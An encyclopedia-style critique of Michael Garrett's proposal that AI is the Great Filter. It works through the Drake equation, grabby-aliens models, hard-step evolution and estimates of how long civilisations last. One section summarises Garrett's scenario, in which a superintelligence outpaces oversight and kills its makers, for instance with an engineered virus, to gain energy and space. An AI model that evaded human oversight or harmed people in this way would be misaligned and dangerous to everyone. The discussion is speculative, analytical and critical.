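# Criticisms of Michael Garrett's hypothesis that AI is the Great Filter

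## Garrett's argument and the premises it needs

The hypothesis that artificial intelligence is the Great Filter is a proposed explanation for why nobody has found a sign of technology from beyond Earth after some sixty years of searching. In the version that the radio astronomer Michael Garrett published in 2024, civilisations arise elsewhere in the Galaxy, but nearly all of them build AI, and it destroys them within a century or two of their learning to send radio signals between the stars. The Galaxy would then hold only one or two such civilisations at any one time, and our telescopes would probably miss them.

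Astronomers call this work SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. They look for technosignatures, which are observable effects of technology. In a workshop report, NASA (2018) traced the word to a 2007 article by the astronomer Jill Tarter, who used it to mean evidence of any technology that changes its surroundings in a way we can detect. Examples include a narrow-band radio signal, a laser pulse, a huge artificial structure passing in front of a star, and the waste heat from any large use of energy. In 1983, David Brin named the lack of any such finding the Great Silence. He describes it in Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014) as "the absence of signals or observable artifacts".

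The Fermi paradox is the argument that makes the silence puzzling. The Galaxy is so old that a civilisation with a head start on us has had ample time to spread across it, so somebody should be here, but nobody is. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traced the argument to papers by Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980. Enrico Fermi only asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Herbert York, who was at the table, remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. Garrett's hypothesis is a detailed form of that last answer. Gray sees no paradox, since the argument rests on guesses about travel and colonisation. Milan Ćirković replied in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) that the problem remains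 regardless of its name.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, treated the puzzle as a question about probabilities. He listed nine steps: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies, tool-using animals, humanity's present state and an explosive colonisation of space. Nothing we can see has reached the ninth step, so at least one of the nine must be far less likely than it looks. Hanson's Great Filter is whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter will give rise to a lasting civilisation that expands through space. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, call the filter early if the hardest step is behind us and late if it is still ahead. Garrett uses Hanson's term more loosely, for any universal barrier that keeps intelligent life from becoming widespread, but he clearly has a late one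 in mind.

### The argument in six steps

Garrett's background is in SETI, not AI research. The Royal Society's *Professor Mike Garrett FRS* describes him as chair of the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics and director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester, though he has since left the Jodrell Bank post. His main scientific work is searching large astronomical data sets for anomalies that might reveal a civilisation using large amounts of energy.

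Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter*, made the case for AI as the Great Filter in *Acta Astronautica*, and he wrote a popular version for The Conversation. Others had already linked AI to the silence. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, describes how scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on SETI in 1971 discussed whether AI might revolutionise or destroy our world, and Garrett himself cites papers from 2021 and 2023 that proposed AI as a filter. Garrett added a timetable and an accompanying calculation.

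The argument needs one more term, artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that far surpasses human abilities. Garrett writes in continuous prose, but his reasoning comes apart into six steps:

1. Technical civilisations arise in the Galaxy.
2. Nearly all of them develop AI, and later ASI.
3. AI destroys them.
4. The destruction comes before they can live independently on several planets.
5. A civilisation therefore communicates for only about 100 to 200 years.
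6. So short a lifetime fits the null results of SETI.

Strictly speaking, only the first four are premises. The fifth is supposed to follow from them, and the sixth is a comparison with observation. All six are called premises here because a critic can reject any one of them.

Garrett assumes the first two premises without arguing for them. This is reasonable in a thought experiment, but it makes the rest of his argument conditional on other civilisations existing and developing roughly as we have.

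Garrett reasons from Earth to explain why hardly any civilisations would see the danger and stop. He argues that countries have different priorities, and that some would bend an agreed rule for strategic advantage. Researchers also work on AI in too many places for anyone to police them all, and the technology moves faster than the people who write the rules. He concludes that regulation will be "very difficult, if not impossible" to achieve, and thinks every technical civilisation will probably misjudge badly the change that AI brings. A universal filter needs a claim this strong, because if one society in ten managed its AI well, AI would be a serious hazard but a poor explanation for a silent Galaxy.

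### Two routes to destruction

Premise 3 covers two quite different disasters, and they leave different things behind.

One danger is war between rival groups within a civilisation, which could happen before any ASI exists. The groups build the AI they already have into autonomous weapons and into defence systems that must decide in real time. Because the machines decide so quickly, a conflict can escalate far beyond what any side intended. Garrett's example of a possible outcome is a global thermonuclear war, which would destroy both the living civilisation and its machines.

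The other is replacement, in which a civilisation does build an ASI and the ASI eliminates its makers. Garrett expects this because an ASI would no longer depend on living beings to keep it running, would improve itself too quickly for oversight to keep up, and, if focused on computational efficiency, might want the energy and space that living beings use. It might come to regard them as a nuisance. He mentions a highly infectious and fatal engineered virus as one means of eliminating them. He thinks it unlikely that the makers could save themselves by merging with their machines, for instance through brain–computer interfaces, because bodies need complicated maintenance, process information slowly and decay, so an AI would gain little from merging.

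A war of the first kind leaves nothing on the planet that thinks, biological or machine. If an ASI instead replaces its makers, what remains is a post-biological civilisation, meaning one of machines that have outlived or replaced the living beings who built them. In his conclusions, Garrett writes of events that end both the biological and the post-biological civilisation, but war is the only mechanism he describes that would destroy the machines too. He does not say what would destroy an ASI that had already eliminated its makers.

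In his popular article for The Conversation, Garrett describes only a military disaster in detail. Nations give more and more power to autonomous AI systems that compete with one another, and the resulting destruction wipes out the AI systems too. He leaves out the virus and the unwanted makers. A reader who knows only the article would think the hypothesis is about war, but the paper gives at least as much space to replacement.

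### The race to other planets

In both disasters, Garrett assumes that the civilisation and its AI share one planet. He thinks the danger would be much smaller for a species spread over several. If AI destroyed the population of one planet, the others could survive and learn from the failure. A cautious species could also test advanced AI at an isolated outpost, so that a failure there would not endanger everyone.

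Premise 4 is about whether advanced AI or settlement of other planets comes first. Progress in AI depends mostly on computation and data, and Garrett thinks that AI can improve itself almost without physical constraint. Spaceflight is limited by energy, materials, a harsh environment and unsolved medical problems. Garrett reports some predictions that machines could surpass human intelligence within a few decades; a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades, possibly centuries. He expects AI to come first everywhere. He also notes the irony that AI would probably be a key tool for getting a species to other planets.

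He derives a lifetime of about 100 to 200 years from this timetable. In The Conversation, he gives a lower figure, under 100 years, counting from 1960, when humans could first send and receive interstellar signals, to about 2040, when he estimates ASI will arrive. He extrapolates both figures from Earth alone, where the outcome is still unknown.

### The Drake equation with Garrett's values

To get from a lifetime to a number of civilisations, Garrett uses the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961:

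N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are communicating by radio at one time. The terms on the right are:

- R, the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year, averaged over its history
- fp, the fraction of stars that have planets
- ne, the average number of planets in each such system with conditions favourable to life
- fl, the fraction of those planets on which life does develop
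- fi, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence arises
- ft, the fraction of those on which an advanced technical civilisation follows
- L, the number of years for which such a civilisation communicates

The terms before L together give a birth rate, so the equation multiplies births per year by length of life. Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, compares it to a radioactive sample in which new nuclei form as fast as old ones decay. Prantzos also warns against the common mistake of treating L as a civilisation's whole lifetime. If N counts civilisations that use radio, L is the length of the radio phase, and a civilisation may live on long after it. Garrett defines L this way beside the equation, though elsewhere he calls it the longevity of a civilisation. The difference doesn't matter in his scenario, because the radio stops when the civilisation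 dies.

Garrett takes a combined value of 0.1 for the three astronomical terms from Prantzos, which means one new habitable planet in the Galaxy every ten years. Prantzos starts with an average of about eight new stars a year, a tenth of which have a mass suitable for life. According to current surveys, about a fifth of these have a planet somewhat like Earth in size and orbit. The product is 0.16, which Prantzos rounds to 0.1 and considers more likely too high than too low.

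The three biological and social terms are another matter, since nobody has measured any of them. Garrett again uses 0.1 for the product, so that one habitable planet in ten eventually produces a technical civilisation. He calls this highly optimistic and says that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. With both figures in place the equation shrinks to

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

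In this calculation, a new civilisation appears in the Galaxy once a century, so there is one at a time if each lasts 100 years and two if each lasts 200. The number is small almost entirely because the lifetime is short. If civilisations lasted a million years and the other values stayed the same, the Galaxy would hold ten thousand of them.

If N is 1 or 2, we would be essentially alone in the Galaxy, as Wilman and colleagues summarise Garrett. Prantzos's formula for the typical distance between civilisations puts two of them roughly 57,000 light-years apart, so neither could receive a reply within its 200 years. Garrett also gives practical reasons why a search would fail. Large radio dishes see only a very small patch of sky at once. If other civilisations leak radio waves as weakly as Earth does, we would struggle to detect the leakage even from nearby stars. Stronger directed signals,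 such as military radar, are detectable from much further away. But with so few sources, astronomers would need to watch roughly the whole sky to have a fair chance of catching one, and present SETI instruments fall far short of that. We should therefore expect silence if civilisations in the Galaxy are short-lived. Garrett claims only that his value of L is consistent with the null results.

Garrett also notes that astronomers have found no sign of civilisations spanning whole star systems or galaxies (Types II and III on the Kardashev scale). He takes this as further support for the idea that something stops civilisations within a few centuries, although he remarks in the same paragraph that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy.

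Garrett therefore recommends regulating AI quickly, under strict international rules that cover military systems too. He also wants more resources for settling other planets, so that a disaster on one would not kill everyone.

### Where the objections fall

Critics who think the rare step lies in our past reject premise 1, or at least the generous numbers that go with it. Others object to premise 3 on the grounds that a superintelligence that replaced its makers should itself be visible, though this objection applies only to replacement and not to war. Critics who say that Garrett assumed the lifetime of a civilisation rather than measuring it dispute premise 5 and the timetable in premise 4. Those who think searches so far have covered too little to support a conclusion dispute premise 6. Many of these objections are older than Garrett's paper and address the general idea, while Wilman and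 colleagues answer him by name. Garrett also explained the same silence without premise 3 in *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett 2025) and *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett 2026). In that account, civilisations survive but pass quickly through the stage at which our instruments could detect them.

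## Would a superintelligence that replaced its makers be visible?

An objection much older than Garrett's paper starts from the fact that an ASI that replaces its makers still exists afterwards. The lasting civilisation in Hanson's definition of the Great Filter doesn't have to be alive. His 1998 essay included tiny self-reproducing machine intelligences among the possible colonists, and in a later blog post, *Two Types of Future Filters*, he wrote of our chances of starting an expanding and visible civilisation without saying what it would be made of. So an ASI that kills its makers has not ended the process Hanson described, because it can take the last step, expansion, in their place. The makers' deaths would explain why we hear nothing from them, but we would still have to explain why we see no sign of the ASI.

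The same problem comes up in the Drake equation, because machines can also transmit signals. If an ASI kept transmitting long after it replaced its makers, L, the length of time a civilization sends detectable signals, would include that period, and Garrett's N, the number of such civilizations in the galaxy, would be far larger than one or two.

### From a bracketed remark to a general argument

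Hanson, writing on his blog about the chance that some future disaster will keep us from using the resources we see in space, added in brackets that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, quoted the remark and built an argument on it. *Great Filter*, an encyclopedia-style article on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, credits Katja Grace with noticing the point first and cites her post of 5 November 2010, "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters" (a light cone is the region that light from an event can reach). The article also cites Hanson's post from the day before, "Beware future filters". Hanson, Lewis and Grace were discussing the general idea, years before Garrett's paper.

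Lewis's text was on the forum LessWrong by December 2012 as *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI is short for unfriendly AI, whose goals conflict with human welfare). A commenter reported that people around the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to the dangers of AI, had always thought that unfriendly AI makes the Great Filter harder to explain. In June 2026 Hanson and Anders Sandberg put the objection again to Ben Golub.

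According to the EA Forum article, a future filter must stop practically every civilisation that reaches it, leave no trace visible from Earth, and be compatible with our own existence. The article considers a runaway superintelligence an unlikely filter because it would probably leave visible traces. It also notes that even the philosopher Nick Bostrom included advanced AI in his list of candidates.

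Lewis also drew a stronger conclusion, that the more confident somebody is of a late filter, the less they should think of expanding AI as the main danger, and vice versa. If the filter is late, many civilisations have reached our stage. We see no expanding AI from any of them, so it can't be what usually happens to civilisations like ours. If expanding AI is what usually happens, few civilisations can have reached our stage, or we would see their machines, so the filter must be early.

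This doesn't mean AI is safe. In Lewis's own example, a given planet might have a chance of one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of producing intelligent life, while an intelligent species has one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The sky would be empty, and we would still be in great danger. His conclusion also applies only to AI that expands, not to an AI that kills everybody and then stays at home, or to a war that destroys the machines too.

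### How a fast expansion hides itself

Perhaps expanding machines exist but are not yet visible to us. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) built a model that shows when this is possible. They call a civilisation grabby if it expands fast, lasts, and visibly changes the space it controls. A quiet civilisation fails to meet at least one of these criteria. The definition covers machines as well as living beings.

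The model has three parameters. One is a power, n, set by the number of very unlikely steps between dead matter and a grabby civilisation. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T grows as Tⁿ. The history of life on Earth suggests a power between about 3 and 9, and Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle value. Another parameter sets how often grabby civilisations arise. To estimate it, they assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within ten million years and that our place and date are not unusual. Today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is then a fair sample of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin.

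The remaining parameter is the speed of expansion. According to the model, grabby civilisations control between a third and a half of the universe by dates like ours. If they expanded slowly, we should see their regions in the sky, most of them much larger than the full Moon. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that these civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

The faster a civilisation expands, the less time others have to see it coming. As a rough example, suppose one starts expanding 100 million light-years away, and ignore the expansion of the universe. Light from its first conquests reaches us after 100 million years. If its frontier moves at a tenth of the speed of light, it arrives 900 million years after that light, so anybody living here has 900 million years of warning. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the warning lasts only 11 million years.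 No new species can evolve here after the frontier has passed. When expansion is that fast, most species that look for such civilisations will therefore see none, even if much of the universe is already occupied.

An empty sky does not rule out expanding ASIs in distant galaxies, but it is harder to reconcile with Garrett's hypothesis, which also posits many short-lived civilisations in our own Galaxy. These civilisations are quiet until one produces an expanding ASI and becomes grabby. Let p be the chance that a quiet civilisation becomes grabby. There are then 1/p quiet civilisations for every grabby one, and since the model makes grabby civilisations very rare, quiet ones can be common only if p is tiny. For us to expect even one other quiet civilisation that was active on our past light cone, meaning at a place and time from which light is just now reaching us, p must be below about 10⁻³.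 The limit falls to about 10⁻⁴ for one to have existed in our Galaxy at any time, and to about 10⁻⁷ for one to be active in our Galaxy now.

Hanson and colleagues assume that quiet civilisations last a million years on average, which they call generous. If the lifetime is shorter, fewer civilisations are active at any moment, and the limits for active civilisations shrink in proportion. A lifetime of 200 years is 5,000 times shorter, so the limit of 10⁻⁷ becomes 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in fifty billion. Yet Garrett's figures give one other civilisation active in our Galaxy now when L is 200 years. The limit on civilisations that existed here at any time stays at 10⁻⁴, since it doesn't depend on how long they last.

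These figures depend on the model, in which grabby civilisations die only if others displace them. The model also uses our date as a sample, which anyone who thinks humanity has no chance of becoming grabby will reject.

### What Garrett's own values require

Garrett's values lead to a similar limit without the grabby-aliens model, though he does not do the calculation himself. His Galaxy produces 0.01 new civilisations a year. Over ten billion years that makes

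0.01 × 10¹⁰ = 10⁸

or a hundred million civilisations. Let q be the fraction of them that leave behind a successor that expands through the Galaxy. The expected number of such successors is 10⁸ × q. If only one civilisation in a million leaves one, we should expect 100 of them, and a single one would be enough to break the silence. To expect fewer than one, q must be below 10⁻⁸. The grabby-aliens limit is stricter still, mainly because a civilisation that can cross between galaxies could reach us from far outside our own.

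The calculation assumes a constant birth rate, which is surely not exactly right, since life had little time to evolve in the early Galaxy. But if civilisations arose only in the last five billion years, the total would fall to fifty million and the limit would only double. The assumption that civilisations' fates are independent matters more. If they are independent and we expect 100 successors, the chance of finding none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if some law of nature made interstellar travel impossible, that would explain all hundred million failures, and this probability would not apply. A good reply to the objection therefore needs a cause common to all civilisations.

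The limit also restricts how Garrett can combine his two disasters. If 99 per cent of civilisations die in wars and one per cent are replaced by ASIs, at most one in a million of those ASIs can expand. If instead half of the ASIs that replace their makers expand, at most one civilisation in fifty million can be replaced.

### Could every successor stay out of sight?

Garrett grants that machines would spread well, yet counts the absence of galaxy-wide civilisations as evidence for his hypothesis. That absence supports some filter, but it cannot support replacement by ASI in particular, because if ASIs travel well, replacement makes a galaxy-wide civilisation more likely. Paul Gilster raises this problem in his reply to Garrett, *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (Centauri Dreams, 2024). He accepts that Garrett's lifespan of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological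 civilisations, but points out that a machine culture's activities should show up in our searches, and so far they haven't.

Garrett's hypothesis avoids this objection if a thermonuclear war kills the makers and destroys their machines, because there is then no successor to look for. But the war would have to come before ASI on practically every planet, and different civilisations might well invent things in a different order. The war would also have to end technological civilisation permanently. If a few survivors rebuilt their technology ten thousand years later, they would face the same danger again but have another chance to get past it, and in a Galaxy with a hundred million civilisations very few need to succeed. The replacement scenario would also avoid the objection if an ASI reliably destroyed itself after killing its makers, but Garrett gives no reason why it should.

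Garrett proposes a common cause, the bad judgement about AI that he thinks is probable in every technical civilisation. Gilster questions the word "probable", which he finds "soaked in our own outlook". He doubts that we can understand what an alien being would value, let alone model it. The evidence is limited to the one technical civilisation we know of, our own, which has not yet met this fate.

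An ASI might also have no wish to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reports that Sergey Popov proposed something like this in 2026. Civilisations may hand more and more of their major decisions to AI, and if the urge to settle the Galaxy comes mainly from prestige or romance, a rational AI would not share it. Popov's idea would help explain why an ASI that replaced its makers might not be visible. It also supplies the common cause that the arithmetic requires, because rationality might lead every ASI to the same conclusion.

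A commenter in the forum thread *Note that AI is certainly not a great filter* gives the usual answer, that an AI with almost any goal could achieve more of it with more energy, and would therefore spread out to collect it. There are exceptions, such as an AI that cared only about stimulating its own reward signal, which might need very little energy. But Garrett can't easily appeal to such an AI, because he suggests that an ASI would kill its makers partly for the energy and space they use, and an AI that needed little would have less reason to do that. An ASI that did kill them for energy and space would have the same reason to expand into other star systems.

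Ivliev thinks that even a rational AI with no desire for an empire would send out probes, to guard against disaster and to observe and preserve life. It could do so quietly and with little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could supply within hours. The probe would cross the Galaxy's disk in about ten million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. If a civilisation launched one probe a year for ten thousand years, and each built two or three more from local materials, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

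Ivliev argues that if the Galaxy were full of quiet machines, some should have reached our neighbourhood. Since we know of none, he concludes that old civilisations in our part of the Galaxy probably never developed self-sustaining industry in space. That fits Garrett's early wars, but not an ASI that survives and keeps building. The argument's weak point is its assumption that we would have noticed the machines, because a 10-kilogram object could easily lie unnoticed among the asteroids. If one does, what we see is compatible with an ASI having replaced its makers. The makers' death would then explain only their own silence, and the rest of the silence would depend on the machines being inconspicuous.

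The reply that an ASI expanding near the speed of light could be on its way to us unseen is weaker within our Galaxy than between galaxies. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so such an ASI must have set out within roughly the last 100,000 years. At Garrett's birth rate, about a thousand civilisations arose in that time. Machines from nearly all the other hundred million would already have arrived.

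Some of Lewis's commenters on LessWrong answered that we could only have evolved in a place the machines had not yet reached, so we can learn little from an empty sky. Others replied that in such a Galaxy nearly all young civilisations would have lived very early, before the first wave of expansion, whereas we did not. They disagree about how to reason from our own existence, but neither view helps Garrett much. If the first expanding ASI closed the Galaxy to new civilisations within 100,000 years, only about a thousand more would arise in the meantime, and his steady rate of one per century would end. *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a forum post from 2023, goes further and supposes that an ASI could travel faster than light, so nobody would ever have any warning. Its author calls the idea very speculative.

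### Other planets as a refuge

The same abilities that should make an ASI visible also weaken Garrett's advice to settle other planets. The advice is sound for surviving a war that stays on one planet, but distance may not help against an ASI that tries to eliminate its makers. A reader of Centauri Dreams remarked that if humans can work out how to reach a space colony, superintelligent machines will get there first because they can withstand much greater acceleration.

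If a superintelligence can't or won't leave its home planet, settlers elsewhere can survive it, and any civilisation that settles another planet in time escapes the filter. If it pursues them, it has begun to expand through space. An isolated outpost could still be useful for testing weaker systems, as Garrett proposes, and an engineered virus would not reach it from another planet unless something carried it there.

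## Short lives or rare beginnings: the 200-year lifetime and a filter in our past

Garrett's calculation depends mostly on the lifetime of 100 to 200 years, which nobody has measured. In The Conversation, he subtracts 1960 from 2040, the year he expects ASI. A reader of Centauri Dreams complained that he had assumed his conclusion and then tried to fit the evidence to it. That seems fair for the lifetime, at least, because he ends it at a disaster he has assumed.

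### How far the figure can move

The date of ASI affects the estimate much less than the delay between ASI and destruction does. If ASI came in 2030, the same subtraction would give a lifetime of 70 years, and if it came in 2100, 140 years. Since N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy, is 0.01 L, it would range only from 0.7 to 1.4. If an ASI and its makers coexisted for 5,000 years before destruction, N would be about 50.

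The time needed to settle other planets sets the upper end of the range, because in Garrett's scenario the disaster has to come first. Counting from 1960, the disaster would have 200 years to happen if we needed until 2160, and 540 years if we needed until 2500. These dates are only time limits for the disaster if the hypothesis is true, and they give no reason to think it will happen. A civilisation that settles other planets before any such disaster may go on for millions of years.

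A few such survivors would spoil the calculation, because L in the Drake equation is an average. Suppose that 99 civilisations in a hundred die after 200 years and the other one lasts ten million. The average is then

0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 10,000,000 ≈ 100,000 years

and N rises from 2 to about 1,000, although nearly every civilisation still dies young. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, make the same complaint about all theories of self-destruction: a mechanism that worked on only 99 per cent of civilisations would do little to explain the silence. So even good evidence that 200 years is typical would not give Garrett the value of L he needs.

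There is also some confusion about when the lifetime begins. Felton (2024), in *New Solution To The Fermi Paradox Suggests The Great Filter Is Nearly*, reports the 100 to 200 years as the time a civilisation has left once it uses AI widely. The lifetime in the equation covers the whole radio phase, which on Earth began some sixty years earlier. That gap is an accident of our history, and a species elsewhere might use radio for a thousand years before it builds a computer.

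### Other estimates of L

Other methods give very different lifetimes. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, leaves AI almost entirely aside and estimates how long a civilisation can last once many people can make a disease that would end it. If E people have that ability and each has a chance P of using it in any year, the average lifetime is less than 1/(E × P), and half of all civilisations are gone after about 0.7/(E × P) years. For E, Sotos counted the scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, roughly 180,000. The median lifetime is then 39 years if each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of setting off the disaster, and 390 years if the chance is one in a hundred million. Sotos also cites an earlier model by Cooper in which an attack typically kills half the population instead of ending the civilisation,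 and the average lifetime is 8,000 years.

Sotos's result is close to Garrett's. If biotechnology alone can limit a civilization's lifetime to a century or two, then a short lifetime, even if we could establish one, would not show that AI was the cause.

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, infer a limit on L from the silence. They assume a million Earth-like planets, each producing one technological civilisation in about five billion years, so that a new one appears every 5,000 years. For the Galaxy to hold no more than one at a time, L can be at most about 5,000 years. They call this an upper bound, not a prediction, and it depends on the birth rate. With Garrett's rate of one civilisation per century, the same reasoning gives a bound of 100 years. Such a bound is not independent evidence for short lives, because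 it is derived from the silence.

A civilisation may also recover from a collapse. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures for our civilisation over 1,000 years. In their model, a civilisation collapses when it runs out of resources or suffers a random shock, such as AI misalignment, then lies dormant for some decades before starting again. Across the ten futures, it was technologically active between 38 and 100 per cent of the time. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are assumptions, and because the model assumes that civilisation always recovers, it can't test whether AI could end a civilisation permanently. But it does show how much Garrett's figure depends on the first collapse being final. According to Sandberg and colleagues, published values of L range from 50 to about ten billion years.

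### Why the silence can't choose

Garrett is right that a short L is consistent with the null results, but they support a short L only if they are more likely when civilisations are short-lived than under a rival explanation. They don't meet that condition, because the search can at best constrain N, which in the Drake equation is the product of L and other factors. A small N could come from a small value of any of them. The table keeps Garrett's astronomical value of 0.1 and varies the other two quantities.

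| Fraction of habitable planets that produce a technical civilisation | Lifetime L | Civilisations at one time, N | Civilisations in ten billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 years | 1 | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 million years | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 years | 0.00001 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 million years | 100,000 | 100 million |

A radio search that finds nothing counts against only the last row. The first two rows predict the same number of radio sources in the sky, so the result doesn't change their relative likelihood, even though civilisations are common and die out at once in one row, and are rare and last a hundred thousand times longer in the other.

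The second row has its own difficulty, since a thousand civilisations lasting ten million years each would have had ample time to spread. But the fraction can be much smaller than one in a million. At 10⁻¹⁰, we should expect a tenth of a civilisation in the whole history of the Galaxy, and L could then have any value. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) puts the lower limit at 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴, below which it would be surprising for even one technological civilisation to arise anywhere in the observable universe. That limit is 22 or 23 powers of ten below the value Garrett chose. If the far smaller fractions that he attributes to biologists are right, the Galaxy in his calculation would be silent even without AI.

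### Candidates for a rare step

The case for an early filter predates Garrett's paper and addresses the Fermi paradox in general. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, gives two signs that a step in evolution may have been very improbable: it happened only once, and it took a long time even after everything it needed was in place. Sight and flight fail the first test because they evolved several times. The origin of life may pass both tests, and so may the step from simple cells to cells with a nucleus, which took some 1.8 billion years. The rise of our species is a weaker candidate by these tests, since it followed quickly from earlier humans.

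In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter found another reason to think that some steps were improbable. Humans appeared when the Earth was nearly five billion years old, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about ten billion years in all. These times are similar even though evolution determines the first and nuclear physics the second. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. But if it usually takes far longer than a star's lifetime, most planets run out of time, and on the few where it does evolve, it mostly appears late.

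Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, uses dice to explain a hard step. Two sixes in a row are likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen. As in the grabby-aliens model, the chance of completing n such steps by time t grows as tⁿ. With five steps, the chance of finishing in the first half of the available time is only 1/32 of the chance of finishing at all, so 31 out of 32 successful planets finish in the second half. On average, successful planets finish after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the available time.

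Climate studies have since shortened the estimate of the Earth's habitable period to about six billion years, five sixths of which have passed, and that matches n = 5. The steps should also be about a billion years apart, and the transitions that Carter picks from the fossil record are 0.6 to 1.3 billion years apart. He settles on five steps, or six if life began on Mars and travelled here. The match is loose, because the expected scatter is as large as the spacing, and anything from four to eight steps would fit.

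We also can't infer from the timing how hard the steps were. If each of five steps had one chance in ten, very roughly one planet in 100,000 would complete them all. If each had one chance in a hundred, it would be one in ten billion, but the predicted dates on Earth would be the same.

### Replacing guesses with ranges

Sandberg and colleagues blame the Fermi paradox on using a single number for each factor in the Drake equation. In their toy example, the chance of a civilisation at any star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion, or an expected 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if you draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of cases, because several factors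 are sometimes low together.

They then did the same with the real equation. For L they gave equal weight to each power of ten between 100 years and ten billion, so Garrett's range of 100 to 200 years got about 4 per cent of the probability. The rate at which life begins got by far the widest range, because nobody knows how often the right chemistry occurs or in how much suitable material. They let this rate vary with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten around one origin per habitable planet. The average N was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. There was a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they instead drew the factors from published estimates, the chances were 30 and 10 per cent.

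When they took the silence into account, their estimate of the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy rose to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, and in the observable universe to between 39 and 85 per cent. The low figures come from a search of a thousand stars that finds nothing, and the high ones from the assumption that nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy.

The change in L matters most for Garrett's hypothesis. Accounting for the silence lowered the median estimate of L from a million years to 450,000 at the lowest, while the median for the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷. Surprising evidence shifts our most uncertain estimates the most, and we are far less sure about how life begins than about how long civilisations last. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

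The result depends heavily on that enormous range for the origin of life, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. But it holds even if the range changes quite a lot. Even with the most optimistic published values for every other factor, there is a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. If biologists narrowed their uncertainty about all the past steps to less than seven powers of ten, however, the conclusion about L could change.

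### Were the steps hard at all?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) use geology and biology to challenge Carter's argument. They examine the five most commonly proposed steps: life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each step seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues doubt that this makes it improbable.

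A step may have happened several times and left only one line of survivors. An amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium around 100 million years ago, much as the ancestors of plants did over a billion years ago. If the three known living species had instead lived and died out in the remote past, nobody today could tell that this had happened twice. The first success may also prevent a second, because the newcomers fill the available niches or permanently change the environment. For example, once photosynthesis had filled the air with oxygen, life could no longer begin the way it first did.

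Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the history of atmospheric oxygen. People need more than half the present level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the Earth's history. We could not have appeared much earlier, however easy the evolutionary steps were. In 2007 Carter thought that the rise of oxygen resulted from a hard step, perhaps the evolution of sex. Mills and colleagues instead cite models in which oxygen would eventually reach modern levels once photosynthesis existed. They admit that if the rise depended on luck, there would still be a hard step, but a geological one.

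Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, and both sides still have evidence from only one planet. Telescopes may help, because if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If Mills and colleagues are right, Garrett's case would be stronger, because his generous fraction of 0.1 would be easier to defend and a late filter would have to account for more of the silence.

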